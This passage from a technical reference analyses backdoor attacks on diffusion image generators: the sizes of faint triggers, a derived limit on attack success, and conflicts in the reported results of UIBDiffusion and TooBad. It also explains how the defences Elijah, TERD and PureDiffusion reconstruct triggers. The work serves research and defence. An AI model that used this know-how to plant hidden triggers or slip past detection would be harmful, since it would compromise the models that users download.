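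## How small a trigger can be

A trigger can be too faint for a person to see in a poisoned photograph, or too faint for a statistical test to find in the starting noise. A trigger that meets one condition may not meet the other, because people notice how much individual pixels change, while a test that knows the pattern can add up tiny shifts from thousands of pixels. How easily such a test finds the trigger therefore depends only on the pattern's Euclidean length (its l2 norm).

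Adding 1.80 to a single value of a CIFAR-10 array gives a pattern of length 1.80, and so does adding 0.032 to all 3,072 values. On a photograph, the first makes a coloured dot and the second is almost invisible, but both shift the noise by the same amount.

### The measured sizes

Han and colleagues compared photographs with and without a trigger, measuring both the largest change to any single value and the length of the whole difference.

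| Dataset | Trigger | Largest change | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | UIBDiffusion | 0.04 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier attacks | 0.47 | 6.21 |
| CelebA-HQ | UIBDiffusion | 0.05 | 12.74 |
| CelebA-HQ | Earlier attacks | 0.80 | 19.84 |

On CelebA-HQ, UIBDiffusion's largest change is 16 times smaller than that of the earlier triggers, but its length is only 1.6 times smaller because its changes are spread over more of the image. On CIFAR-10, a pattern that changed every value by the maximum of 0.04 would have a length of 2.2. The UIBDiffusion trigger has a length of 1.80, so it must change most of the image by nearly that maximum. An earlier trigger could reach its length of 6.21 by changing as few as 175 values by 0.47 each.

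These figures make it plausible that people would overlook the UIBDiffusion trigger, but they don't prove it, because the same change is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass and neither number reflects this.

The trigger is harder to find in the noise for an observer who doesn't know its pattern. Such an observer might add up the squares of all the values in the array. For ordinary CIFAR-10 noise, this sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78. A trigger of length 1.80 raises the average by 1.80², or about 3, and one of length 6.21 raises it by only 39, so a single triggered array looks ordinary by this measure. The backdoored model can detect the trigger much more reliably because it learned the pattern during training.

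### A limit on the attack success rate

Even a model that has learned the exact pattern will sometimes mistake ordinary noise for triggered noise, or the reverse, which limits how well the backdoor can work. This limit is this reference's own calculation and does not come from the papers.

Suppose the attacker adds the trigger τ to standard Gaussian noise and changes nothing else. Let p_0 be the share of ordinary starting noises from which the same model produces the target image. Then

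ASR − p_0 ≤ 2Φ(‖τ‖/2) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

This is because the model can be used as a detector for the trigger. If it outputs the target image, we guess that the noise contained the trigger, and otherwise we guess that it did not. The ASR is then the detector's hit rate and p_0 is its false alarm rate, so the gap between them cannot exceed the gap for the best possible detector.

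The best detector, described in the previous section, gives each array a score. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the score has a mean of 0 for ordinary noise and ‖τ‖ for triggered noise. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is largest when the detection threshold is halfway between the two means, at ‖τ‖/2.

For a trigger of length 1.80, the threshold is 0.90. About 82% of triggered arrays and 18% of ordinary ones score above it. The limit is the difference between these rates, which is 0.63 when calculated before rounding. A model that reached this limit by producing the hat whenever the score was above the threshold would also produce it in 18% of ordinary generations.

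More poisoned examples or longer training can bring a model closer to the limit but cannot raise it. The choice of sampler doesn't change the limit either, because the fresh noise an SDE sampler adds contains no information about the trigger.

A model can reach a higher ASR by drawing the line lower, but it then produces the target more often without the trigger. For a given ASR, the share of ordinary generations that show the target is at least

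Φ(Φ⁻¹(ASR) − ‖τ‖)

The table applies both formulas to triggers on CIFAR-10. If a paper limits the trigger's values instead of reporting its length, the table uses the greatest length the limit allows.

| Trigger | Length | Limit on ASR − p_0 | Least p_0 if ASR is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIBDiffusion, as measured | 1.80 | 0.63 | 70% |
| UIBDiffusion, if pixel scaling doubles the length | 3.60 | 0.93 | 10% |
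| TooBad, greatest length | 3.72 | 0.94 | 8% |
| Earlier attacks, as measured | 6.21 | 0.998 | 0.005% |
| Li and colleagues' fixed pattern, greatest length | 11.1 | above 0.9999 | practically 0 |

The limit is consistent with the visible triggers, and with the learned pattern of Li and colleagues if that pattern used most of its allowance. It conflicts with the results for UIBDiffusion and, less severely, with those for TooBad.

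### Why larger images allow fainter triggers

A limit of 0.99 requires a trigger of length 5.15, whatever the size of the image. The attacker can spread that length evenly over all the values in the array, so a larger array needs a smaller change to each value. The change per value is 5.15/√3072, or about 0.093, at 32×32×3, and about 0.012 at 256×256×3.

UIBDiffusion's CelebA-HQ trigger is far above this minimum. Its length is 12.74, which puts the limit so close to 1 that a perfect attack is possible in principle, even though the trigger changes no value by more than 0.05. The trigger's size is therefore compatible with the 100% success rate that Han and colleagues report. An invisible trigger is hardest to justify on small images, which researchers have used in most of their experiments.

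In a latent diffusion model, how small a trigger can be depends on the size of the compressed latent array, not the size of the finished picture. Truong and Le use a 64×64 latent array for CelebA-HQ. If each position holds three numbers, every number would have to change by about 0.046.

If the starting noise has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the formulas apply to ‖τ‖/σ. An NCSN never fades the image out, so it has to start from noise much stronger than the image. With σ = 10, for example, a trigger of length 1.80 would count as 0.18, and the limit would be 0.07. UIBDiffusion reached an ASR of 82% on an NCSN by poisoning 98% of the examples. With a limit of 0.07, at least 75% of the ordinary generations would also have shown the hat. The FID of 73.3 in that experiment is compatible with many unwanted hats.

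### The conflict with the reported results

On a CIFAR-10 DDPM, Han and colleagues report an ASR of 100% at a poison rate of 5%. With a trigger of length 1.80, at least 70% of the ordinary generations would also have to be hats, which would make the FID very poor. But they report FIDs between 19.0 and 19.6 at this poison rate, slightly better than the 20.3 they give for the untampered model.

A small sample can't explain the conflict. The average MSE in these experiments was about 0.002, and a generation that misses the hat completely has an MSE of about 0.24, so complete misses can't have made up more than about 1% of the generations.

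TooBad has a milder version of the same problem. Truong and Le report an ASR of 98% at a poison rate of 5% and 99% at 10%. If the trigger is no longer than 3.72, 5% to 8% of ordinary generations would have to show the target. They themselves warn that a model that occasionally does this is easy to detect.

The limit is a mathematical result, so either at least one of its assumptions must be false in these experiments or a reported figure must be wrong. The most likely error is the assumption that the noise contained a trigger of the stated length and nothing else.

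### Pixel scaling

Pixel values are often scaled to between 0 and 1, but diffusion models usually work with values between −1 and 1. The same change to an image is twice as large on the second scale. Han and colleagues don't say which scale they used to measure their triggers.

If the earlier trigger was the grey box, its measured size of 0.47 suggests the 0 to 1 scale. A mid-grey pixel can differ from any other by at most 0.5 on that scale, and by at most 1 on the other scale. A box large enough to cover some very dark or very bright pixels would come close to the maximum, and 0.47 is close to 0.5.

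If so, the UIBDiffusion trigger has a length of 3.60 when the software adds it to the noise, and the limit rises to 0.93, which is still too low. An ASR of 99% would require hats in at least 10% of the ordinary generations, or 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the evaluation. I would expect so many copies of one picture to raise the FID noticeably.

Scaling is a less natural explanation for TooBad. Its search adds the trigger directly to the starting noise, so the limit of 0.15 on each value should already be on the scale of the noise.

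### A stronger trigger

The reported sizes may also describe a weaker trigger than the one in the main experiments. Han and colleagues tried values of 0.05 and 0.1 for the trigger's strength, s, but don't say which value they used when measuring its size.

The stronger trigger also needed less training. It reached an ASR of 100% with 2% of the examples poisoned, although some of the target pictures were still poor after 50 passes through the training data. Counting poor copies as successes may have raised that figure. Truong and Le made their own UIBDiffusion trigger using the published settings and measured an ASR of only 2% at the same poison rate. A difference in trigger strength could explain part of the gap.

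Doubling s doubles the trigger's length. If the reported sizes refer to s = 0.05 and the main experiments used 0.1, the length was 3.60 without any change of scale. If the change of scale doubled it again, the length was 7.20, which puts the limit above 0.999 and removes the conflict. The largest change would then be 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 20 of the 255 brightness levels. A trigger of that size is still much fainter than a stop sign, but it is harder to call imperceptible.

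The trigger could also have been stronger at generation than in training. The formula for the poisoned photographs includes the strength s, but the description of generation mentions only noise with the trigger added. If s was 0.05 and the software left it out during generation, the trigger would be 20 times as long there, with a length of 36, and would no longer be faint in the noise, though it would still be faint in the training data.

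### What the black images suggest

The limit applies to any kind of output, including the black images that an untampered DDPM produced from triggered noise. An untampered model almost never turns ordinary noise into a black image, so adding a trigger of length 1.80 can make it produce one at most 63% of the time. At least 37% of the images should still look ordinary. Backdoor training can't explain a larger effect, because this model wasn't poisoned.

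The SSIM values suggest that far fewer were ordinary. The untampered NCSN produced ordinary pictures from triggered noise, and their average SSIM with the hat was 0.033. Han and colleagues report 0.0004 for the untampered DDPM. If ordinary pictures from the two models resemble the hat about equally, and black ones score no lower than zero, at most about 1% of the DDPM's pictures were ordinary.

One weakness of this evidence is that the same value, 0.0004, appears for BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, although their triggers differ. The researchers may have measured the value once with a visible trigger and reused it.

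However, some of the black images that Truong and Le got from failed attacks were made with UIBDiffusion's trigger. Both groups built on VillanDiffusion, so a quirk in the shared software could explain why both got black images.

For example, the software might store the trigger as a picture with values between 0 and 1, then convert it to the scale from −1 to 1 as it would a photograph. A value of 0, which is black, would become −1, and a value of 0.04 would become −0.92. Adding the converted trigger to the noise would then lower almost every value by about 1.

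That array has a length of about 55, so the limit no longer matters. An untampered DDPM could well turn such dark noise into a black picture. An NCSN would be less affected because its starting noise is much stronger, which fits the ordinary pictures it produced. All this is conjecture, but it could be checked against the code that adds the trigger at generation.

### Recovered triggers that are too far away

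TooBad tests three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, which researchers call trigger inversion. Truong and Le measure the distance between each reconstruction and the true trigger. The distances for TooBad are also odd, falling between 40.2 and 41.2 with all three defences.

If the true trigger has a length of at most 3.7, a defence that returned all zeros would have come within 3.7 of it. The actual reconstructions must have been at least 36 long, about ten times the length of the trigger they were meant to match. Either the searches failed very badly, or the array used as the true trigger was much longer than the stated limit. A hidden shift of −1 in every value would make it long enough.

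Failed searches are also a reasonable explanation. The distances for the visible stop sign were between 24 and 38, so large errors aren't limited to faint triggers. The figures might also be squared distances, in which case 41 would mean a distance of 6.4, which is still worse than guessing zeros.

### Testing for something besides the trigger

The noise could also have contained a photograph, as it does in UIBDiffusion's poisoned training examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph scaled from −1 to 1, with values typically 0.5 from zero, has a length of about 28, which is enough for a nearly perfect attack. But Han and colleagues don't mention a photograph in their test input, and an untampered model given different photographs would probably produce varied pictures rather than uniformly black ones.

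A shift of −1 would have much the same effect as a photograph. If the network has learned to detect the photograph instead of τ, it might treat uniformly darkened noise as a very dark photograph. The universal perturbation might then contribute nothing.

Two runs of the same backdoored model would test this, one starting from noise with the shift but without τ, and the other from noise with τ at its reported length but without the shift. If the hat appeared only with the shift, a defender could find the trigger in the noise without difficulty, even though it would still be hard to see in the poisoned photographs. The average of a CIFAR-10 noise array normally stays within a few hundredths of zero, so the defender could spot a shift of −1 by averaging a single array.

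## Attack success and image quality compared with visible triggers

A faint trigger is only useful to an attacker if the backdoor still works and the ordinary images still look good. Visible triggers achieve both at fairly low poison rates. Han and colleagues report that their faint trigger does even better than visible triggers, but Truong and Le retested the attack and found that it does worse.

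### How well visible triggers work

In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues backdoored a public CIFAR-10 model using two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, and tested each with five target images. They concluded that a poison rate of 5% was enough for most trigger-target pairs. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues put the figure at about 10%, probably because they tested mainly ODE samplers, which need more poisoned examples.

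With the stop sign as the trigger, the hat as the target and DDPM's own sampler, the MSE at a poison rate of 10% was 0.004. If every generation either reproduced the hat or missed it completely, that MSE means just under 2% missed. A higher poison rate also reduces the training needed. At 20%, ten passes through the training data were enough for the model to produce the hat.

With either trigger, the backdoored models had a better FID on ordinary images than the clean model at poison rates below 30%. Above that, the choice of trigger and target mattered more. The grey box trigger always gave a worse FID than the stop sign, especially at 70% and 90%, and a plain box as the target gave a much worse FID than the hat at 50%. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple patterns make it easier for the model to overfit to the target.

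In VillanDiffusion, models with the hat as their target had a better FID than the clean model at all poison rates below 70%. At 90%, their FID was only about 10% worse.

Backdoors were harder to implant with face images, and both papers needed a poison rate of about 20% on CelebA-HQ. They report different effects on image quality. In BadDiffusion, the FID was about 10% better than the clean model's even at a poison rate of 50%, while in VillanDiffusion it was 25% to 85% worse at 20%. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the damage, but the VillanDiffusion experiments had already made 15 times as many passes through the data as those in BadDiffusion. They also used different samplers and smaller batches, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

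### UIBDiffusion at a poison rate of 5%

Han and colleagues compared UIBDiffusion with BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion models that used visible triggers. They trained all the models on CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs. At a poison rate of 5%, UIBDiffusion had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion. Its average structural similarity (SSIM) to the target was 0.98, compared with 0.69 for both BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. The two older attacks should match here because their losses are identical for SDE samplers.

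The advantage disappears when the attacker can poison more of the data. From 20% upwards, all three attacks had an SSIM of 0.99.

Like the 43.75% for the original universal perturbation, the 56% may come from as few as 16 images, 9 of them successes. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A rate of about 69% would fit the average SSIM if each generation was either a good copy or a complete miss. At that rate, UIBDiffusion's lead would be about 30 percentage points instead of 44.

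The 100% for UIBDiffusion has better support, because its low MSE leaves room for very few complete misses.

The training times, by contrast, give no sign that the faint trigger is easier to learn. Han and colleagues needed a poison rate of 30% for their trigger to reach an ASR of 100% within ten passes, whereas the visible triggers in BadDiffusion produced the hat after ten passes at 20%. The comparison is loose because Chou and colleagues did not require every generation to succeed.

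### What the faint trigger costs in image quality

Han and colleagues give their most detailed figures for models whose target was the shoe. The attack success rate for these models was 100% at every poison rate of 5% or more.

| Poison rate | FID | Change from the unpoisoned model | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.3 | – | 0.2405 |
| 5% | 19.1 | −6% | 0.0027 |
| 10% | 19.0 | −7% | 0.0014 |
| 20% | 19.9 | −2% | 0.0002 |
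| 30% | 20.6 | +1% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 22.8 | +12% | 0.00004 |
| 70% | 26.6 | +31% | 0.000003 |
| 90% | 38.0 | +87% | 0.000002 |

An attacker would have little reason to go beyond 10%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error at 5% corresponds to a typical difference of 13 brightness levels out of 255. At 20% the difference is about 4 levels, and at 90% it is less than half a level. Few people would notice the improvement from 20% to 90%, but the FID nearly doubles over that range.

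The small gain in FID at 5% and 10% may not mean much. The two triggers made with different classifiers differed by 0.6 in FID, so differences of that size can arise without any change in the method. The extra training on clean photographs could also explain the gain, as it probably does for visible triggers.

The unpoisoned model's error in the first row, 0.2405, seems to have been measured against the hat instead of the shoe. Chou and colleagues measured an error of 0.241 against the hat and 0.338 against the shoe for an unpoisoned model. Perhaps someone copied the row from a table for the hat. This would not affect the FID column, because an unpoisoned model has no target.

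At high poison rates, the faint trigger appears to reduce image quality more than a visible one does. Its FID was 87% worse at a poison rate of 90%, compared with about 10% worse for the visible triggers in VillanDiffusion. But the VillanDiffusion models were trained for twice as many passes through the data, and so trained twice as much on the remaining clean photographs. They also used a different target and mostly different samplers.

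At low poison rates, FIDs from different papers are even harder to compare. Han and colleagues started from the same public CIFAR-10 model as BadDiffusion and also computed the FID from 10,000 generated images. But they measured 20.3 for the untampered model, 5.5 points higher than the 14.8 that Chou and colleagues measured.

The improvement from fine-tuning also differs. At a poison rate of 10%, the BadDiffusion models improved on the clean FID by 26% to 50%, and UIBDiffusion by only 7%. This difference more likely comes from how Han and colleagues trained or measured the models than from the faint trigger, because they found comparable FIDs for the visible triggers when they measured them in the same way.

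### The re-run in TooBad

Truong and Le compared their attack with VillanDiffusion, with a stop sign as the trigger, and UIBDiffusion, with a trigger they made using the published settings. The target was again the hat. The table shows their results for the two older attacks alongside those of Han and colleagues.

| Measured by | Poison rate | ASR, visible trigger | ASR, UIBDiffusion | SSIM, visible trigger | SSIM, UIBDiffusion |
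|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 5% | 56% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Truong and Le | 5% | 38% | 16% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Truong and Le | 10% | 96% | 74% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Both attacks rarely succeeded at lower poisoning rates. At a 3% rate, the stop sign had an ASR of 3% and UIBDiffusion had 7%. The failed attacks produced the black images with deceptively high SSIM values mentioned earlier. This is odd because the black images that Han and colleagues got from an untampered model scored almost zero. The artefacts may explain the difference.

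The ASR climbs so steeply between poison rates of 5% and 10% that a small difference in efficiency produces a large difference in ASR. If the stop sign's ASR rises evenly between the measured points, it would match UIBDiffusion's 74% at a poison rate of about 8% instead of 10%, and its 16% at just under 4% instead of 5%. On these figures, an attacker who switches from the stop sign to the faint trigger needs about a quarter to a third more poisoned examples. This disadvantage is modest for a trigger that people are unlikely to see, but Han and colleagues report an advantage.

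### What could explain the disagreement

The two groups do not disagree much about the visible trigger. An ASR of 38% is statistically consistent with 9 successes out of 16, and the SSIM values of 0.69 and 0.54 are fairly close for a poison rate at which success changes so quickly. Truong and Le also measured an MSE of 0.0043 for the stop sign at 10%, almost the same as the 0.004 from the BadDiffusion experiments. The conflict is therefore mostly about UIBDiffusion's own trigger, and a good explanation has to identify something that affects that trigger but not the stop sign.

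Different success thresholds could explain part of the gap in ASR. Truong and Le count a generation as a success only if its distance from the target is low, while Han and colleagues give no threshold and may have counted some poor copies. A lenient threshold would also raise the stop sign's ASR. The trigger's MSE of 0.0825 in the re-run would be expected if 66% of the generations had succeeded completely, so many that Truong and Le counted as failures must have been partial copies of the hat.

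But a difference in thresholds cannot explain the conflict in MSE, which does not depend on a threshold. At a poison rate of 5%, UIBDiffusion's MSE was about 0.002 in the original experiments and 0.187 in the re-run, almost a hundred times higher.

Random variation between training runs is also an unlikely cause at 5%. Truong and Le averaged three runs, so a single run with an ASR of 100% would have brought the average to at least 33%, but it was 16%. Random variation could have had a larger effect at 10%. Two runs with an ASR of 100% and one with 22% would give the reported average of 74%.

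Both groups fine-tuned a pretrained model on CIFAR-10 with the VillanDiffusion loss for SDE samplers, using 1,000 denoising steps, 50 passes through the data, and the same learning rate and batch size. These similarities make the conflict harder to explain. Both comparisons also share the limitation of short training, since Chou and colleagues used 100 passes in most of their own CIFAR-10 experiments for VillanDiffusion.

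The number of passes determines how often the network trains on poisoned examples. At a poison rate of 5%, 50 passes through 50,000 photographs give it 125,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. At the same rate, 100 passes give it 250,000, the same number as 50 passes at 10%. In the re-run, doubling the poison rate from 5% to 10% raised the stop sign's ASR from 38% to 96%. Longer training at 5% might have had a similar effect, so neither group's figure is necessarily the highest ASR possible with a visible trigger at that rate.

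That leaves the trigger itself, especially its strength, which the main text of TooBad does not give. The trigger would be much harder for the model to detect at half the strength, or if the software added it on the wrong pixel scale, and neither mistake would affect the stop-sign trigger.

Truong and Le also had to train a new generator network, which would have produced a different pattern. The pattern alone is a less convincing explanation, because Han and colleagues made two triggers with different classifiers, and both worked every time at this poison rate. If the method is that dependable, the success rate should not fall to 16% with a third pattern of the same strength.

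The limit calculated in the previous section is more consistent with the re-run. With a trigger of the published length, 1.80, an ASR of 16% is possible with unwanted hats in only about 0.3% of ordinary generations, but an ASR of 74% would require them in at least 12%. The low figures from Truong and Le are therefore roughly what a trigger of the published size could achieve, while the figures from Han and colleagues suggest that their trigger was effectively stronger.

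A faint trigger can still work at this poison rate. The learned pattern of Li and colleagues did, although it may have been much longer than UIBDiffusion's.

Both groups also had an interest in the outcome, and each group's attack comes first in its own tables. Han and colleagues had good reason to find a strength at which their trigger worked well, while Truong and Le had little reason to spend time improving a rival attack. UIBDiffusion is TooBad's closest competitor because both use invisible triggers, so a weak result for UIBDiffusion makes TooBad look more necessary.

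An honest mistake would probably also have hurt UIBDiffusion, because Truong and Le could use the stop sign as VillanDiffusion provides it but had to rebuild the UIBDiffusion trigger from a description. The simplest way to settle this would be to train with the original trigger file in both groups' software and measure the length of the pattern each program adds to the noise.

### Faces and latent models

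Truong and Le repeated the comparison on CelebA-HQ with a latent diffusion model.

| Poison rate | Attack | ASR | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | VillanDiffusion | 32% | 0.121 | 0.423 |
| 5% | UIBDiffusion | 19% | 0.186 | 0.188 |
| 5% | TooBad | 98% | 0.003 | 0.945 |
| 10% | VillanDiffusion | 76% | 0.051 | 0.789 |
| 10% | UIBDiffusion | 71% | 0.046 | 0.722 |
| 10% | TooBad | 99% | 0.002 | 0.965 |

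The visible trigger again leads UIBDiffusion, but at 10% the gap is only five percentage points and UIBDiffusion has the lower MSE. Without information about the spread between runs, it would be fair to call the 10% result a tie.

Han and colleagues report an ASR of 100% on CelebA-HQ at a poison rate of 20%, with the cat as the target. This does not contradict the re-run, which only tested poison rates up to 10%. Visible triggers succeeded on faces at about the same rate in BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, so the result does not show an advantage for the faint trigger.

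A latent model is not well suited to testing UIBDiffusion. The method makes a pattern that fools a classifier of photographs, but a latent model works on a compressed array instead of pixels. There is no particular reason to expect that any advantage the pattern might have in a pixel-based model would survive the compression. TooBad avoids this problem because it computes its trigger with a diffusion model and can do so directly in the compressed array.

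### Score-based models

The disagreement is reversed for score-based models (NCSN), where Truong and Le report a much higher ASR for UIBDiffusion than the paper that introduced it does.

| Poison rate | UIBDiffusion, measured by Han and colleagues | UIBDiffusion, measured by Truong and Le | VillanDiffusion, measured by Truong and Le | TooBad, measured by Truong and Le |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | – | 0% | 0% | 69% |
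| 45% | – | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 12% | 65% | 70% | 98% |
| 70% | 29% | 69% | 72% | 100% |
| 90% | 34% | – | – | – |
| 98% | 82% | – | – | – |

This makes it less likely that Truong and Le simply neglected UIBDiffusion. It also rules out one group's software always producing a stronger trigger than the other's, unless something else about the score-based experiments reverses the effect.

One possible cause is the extra bare-trigger examples that VillanDiffusion uses for score-based models. The published training procedure for UIBDiffusion doesn't include them. If Truong and Le used them for both older attacks, their UIBDiffusion model would have had an easier task than the original. This would also explain why the two older attacks did almost equally well in the re-run.

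The original UIBDiffusion figures come from a small sample but are roughly consistent with one another. Han and colleagues illustrate the result at a poison rate of 98% with 100 randomly chosen generations. If they counted successes among 100 images at each rate, the true success rate behind the 12% reported at a poison rate of 50% could be about 6% to 20%, still far below 65%. The SSIM at that poison rate was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for an untampered model, so most of the generations must have failed to reproduce the hat.

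In the same experiment, the FID was 24.2 without poisoning, 41.8 at a poison rate of 50%, 30.5 at 70% and 38.6 at 90%. Raising the poison rate from 50% to 70% should not improve the ordinary images by 11 points, so the training was probably unstable, and a second run might have given quite different values.

The re-run has a more serious problem. For UIBDiffusion at a poison rate of 50%, Truong and Le report an ASR of 65% and an MSE of 0.412. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no generation can have an MSE above 1. Even if every failure had that maximum error, the failures would add only 0.35 to the average, so the successes would need an average error of about 0.095. An untampered NCSN, which produces ordinary pictures, had an error of 0.106 against the hat. The successful copies would therefore be barely closer to the hat than ordinary pictures are.

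The other figures near 0.4 in the same table also look implausible. VillanDiffusion has an MSE of 0.428 at an ASR of 70%, which by the same reasoning would mean that its successful outputs have a higher error than an untampered model's pictures. A misplaced decimal point is a plausible explanation, since errors of about 0.04 would fit these success rates much better. This correction would still leave an inconsistency, because TooBad would have a slightly lower error at a poison rate of 25%, where its ASR is 69%, than at 30%, where its ASR is 84%.

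The sudden rise between 45% and 50% is also hard to believe. Poisoning another 2,500 photographs raises the ASR of both older attacks from 0% to at least 65%, but then poisoning 10,000 more adds only two to four percentage points. Success rose more gradually on CIFAR-10 with a DDPM and in the original UIBDiffusion experiment.

The figure for the visible trigger has some outside support. Chou and colleagues reached an ASR of about 70% on an NCSN when the extra bare-trigger examples amounted to 70% of the dataset, and their FID rose by 12.7%. In its original experiment, UIBDiffusion reached an ASR of 29% at a poison rate of 70%, and its FID rose by 26%. It exceeded the visible trigger's ASR only at a poison rate of 98%, where the FID tripled. On score-based models, even UIBDiffusion's own results therefore favour the visible trigger, although the two groups may have composed their poisoned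 examples differently.

### TooBad's own results

Truong and Le claim that their trigger needs far fewer poisoned examples than UIBDiffusion or a stop-sign trigger. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for three target images.

| Poison rate | Hat | Cat | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| 2% | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| 5% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

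At a poison rate of 1%, the network trains on 25,000 poisoned examples over 50 passes, counting repeats. The stop-sign trigger in the same paper had five times as many at a rate of 5%, but succeeded only 38% of the time. Truong and Le also report that at 5% their attack nears an ASR of 100% after three to five passes, when both older attacks still fail completely.

If these figures are right, a faint trigger can work better than a visible one. The advantage would come from either the choice of pattern or its size, since TooBad's limits allow a trigger about twice as large as UIBDiffusion's published one.

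TooBad's lead over the stop-sign trigger shrinks as the poison rate rises. Truong and Le write that TooBad beats the older attacks on every measure at a 10% poison rate, but in their table the stop-sign model has a higher SSIM with the hat target image (0.986 against 0.961). TooBad had the higher ASR (99% against 96%) and the lower MSE, so it failed less often, but its successful copies may have been slightly less faithful. An attacker who can poison 10% of the data and doesn't mind a visible trigger would gain little in attack success by switching to TooBad.

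Truong and Le compared image quality by planting each attack in the same five pretrained models at poison rates from 0.2% to 5%. TooBad's models had the lowest FID and the lowest MSE. The older attacks mostly fail at these rates, so any damage they did to ordinary images came with little attack success. TooBad's low FID is surprising because, by the limit calculated in the previous section, a trigger of the stated size should cause enough unwanted copies of the target to raise the FID.

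BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion all appeared before TooBad, so their measurements cannot confirm its results. Truong and Le's results on the stop sign closely match those of BadDiffusion, which makes a general fault in their CIFAR-10 training or scoring less likely. This match does not test their optimised trigger. To test it, another group would have to plant the trigger and measure its length in the noise, the ASR, and how often the target appears without it.

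## Detecting and removing the backdoor

A defender who downloads a model has its weights but doesn't know the trigger, the target image or whether there is a backdoor. With a classifier, the defender can take each label in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes images towards it. A generator has no labels, and the target could be any picture, so most defenders use trigger inversion, which means trying to reconstruct the trigger from the traces it leaves in the network's predictions.

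### How Elijah searches for the trigger

Given noise containing the trigger r, a BadDiffusion model outputs the noise ε plus a scaled copy of the trigger, k_t·r. Averaging the outputs over many triggered noise arrays cancels the noise and leaves k_t·r. At the first denoising step, k_t is close to ½, so the average output is about 0.3 at a pixel where the trigger's value is 0.6. For noise without the trigger, the average is close to zero.

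An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, turned this shift into a search. (Three of them had also devised BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion.) They look for the pattern τ that minimises

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λ·τ‖

Here M(ε + τ, T) is the network's output at the first denoising step, and λ is the expected dose, set to 0.5 for a DDPM. The search starts from some pattern and repeatedly adjusts its values to reduce the mismatch. It uses only the first step because the defender knows the input there and would have to run the sampler to get the input for later steps.

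A pattern of zeros also satisfies the equation, even in a clean model, so the result depends on where the search starts. An and colleagues therefore test the pattern they find by adding it to fresh noise and generating a batch of images. They measure how noisy each image is and the average distance between pairs of images, which they call the uniformity score. In a backdoored model, both should be low because the images are copies of the target.

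The defender can train a detector on these two measurements, using clean models and models backdoored by a different attack. If the defender has only clean models, they can instead set a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 5% of them.

To remove the backdoor, An and colleagues fine-tune the model so that its output for ε + τ matches its output for ε. Fine-tuning could also make the two match by changing the output for ε to the backdoored one, so they use a frozen copy of the model to keep the outputs for ε close to the originals. The fine-tuning needs clean images, but the model can generate them, and An and colleagues report that these generated images work about as well as 10% of the real data. If τ is wrong, the true trigger may still work after fine-tuning.

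### TERD's unified loss and KL-divergence test

The right value of λ depends on the attack. In a VillanDiffusion model trained for ODE samplers, the dose is twice as large, or close to 1 at the first step. According to *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), TrojDiff relies on an altered sampler and adds no dose to the network's output. *TERD* describes Elijah's 0.5 as a compromise between attacks and gives 1 as the correct value for BadDiffusion. It is right that 0.5 doesn't suit every attack, but its own formula gives about 0.5 for BadDiffusion, so Elijah's value suits that attack.

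TERD avoids the problem by comparing two noise arrays that carry the same trigger. If the unknown dose is d, the network outputs ε_1 + d·r for one and ε_2 + d·r for the other. The defender knows both noises and can subtract them, which leaves d·r in each case. The difference between these remainders is zero, whatever the value of d. Mo and colleagues therefore minimise

‖(F(x_1) − ε_1) − (F(x_2) − ε_2)‖ − w·‖r‖

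where F is the network, x_1 and x_2 are the two triggered arrays, and w is a small weight. The last term rewards longer patterns, which keeps the search away from zero. For score-based models, the score takes the place of the noise.

The noisy arrays also contain a little of the target image, which the defender doesn't know. TERD first uses a random image in its place, since the target has almost no effect near the start of generation. It then runs a ten-step DDIM sampler on its current estimate of the trigger and uses the result as a better guess at the target. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that the estimated trigger's average distance from the true one was 21.9 with only the random image and 18.3 with both stages.

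TERD decides whether a model is backdoored by examining the recovered pattern instead of the generated images. Mo and colleagues report that this pattern is close to zero in clean models. For each value r_i in the pattern, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between noise with the pattern added and ordinary noise, which is ½·r_i² if the noise has variance 1. They then take the mean and variance of these divergences.

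A pattern that covers the whole image raises the mean divergence, while a patch mainly raises the variance. For example, a patch of 588 values, each 0.5, gives a CIFAR-10 array a mean divergence of 0.024 and a variance of 0.0024. Spreading the same total divergence evenly over the array leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance to zero. TERD flags a model if either measure is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean models.

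The result for clean models is empirical, and the loss does not guarantee it. If a clean network returned its noisiest inputs almost unchanged, the two remainders would cancel for any pattern, and the last term would favour a pattern with a large norm.

TERD also uses the recovered pattern to check individual inputs. It rejects a noise array if the array is more probable with the pattern than without it. The check takes about 0.003 seconds. Mo and colleagues report no errors on visible triggers, but the limit calculated earlier means that no such check can be reliable for a very short trigger.

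### PureDiffusion's use of many steps

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) applies Elijah's idea to more than one step. Its formula for the dose in BadDiffusion is the same as k_t, which depends on the noise schedule but not on the trigger. A defender who knows the schedule and assumes this attack can therefore calculate the dose at every step.

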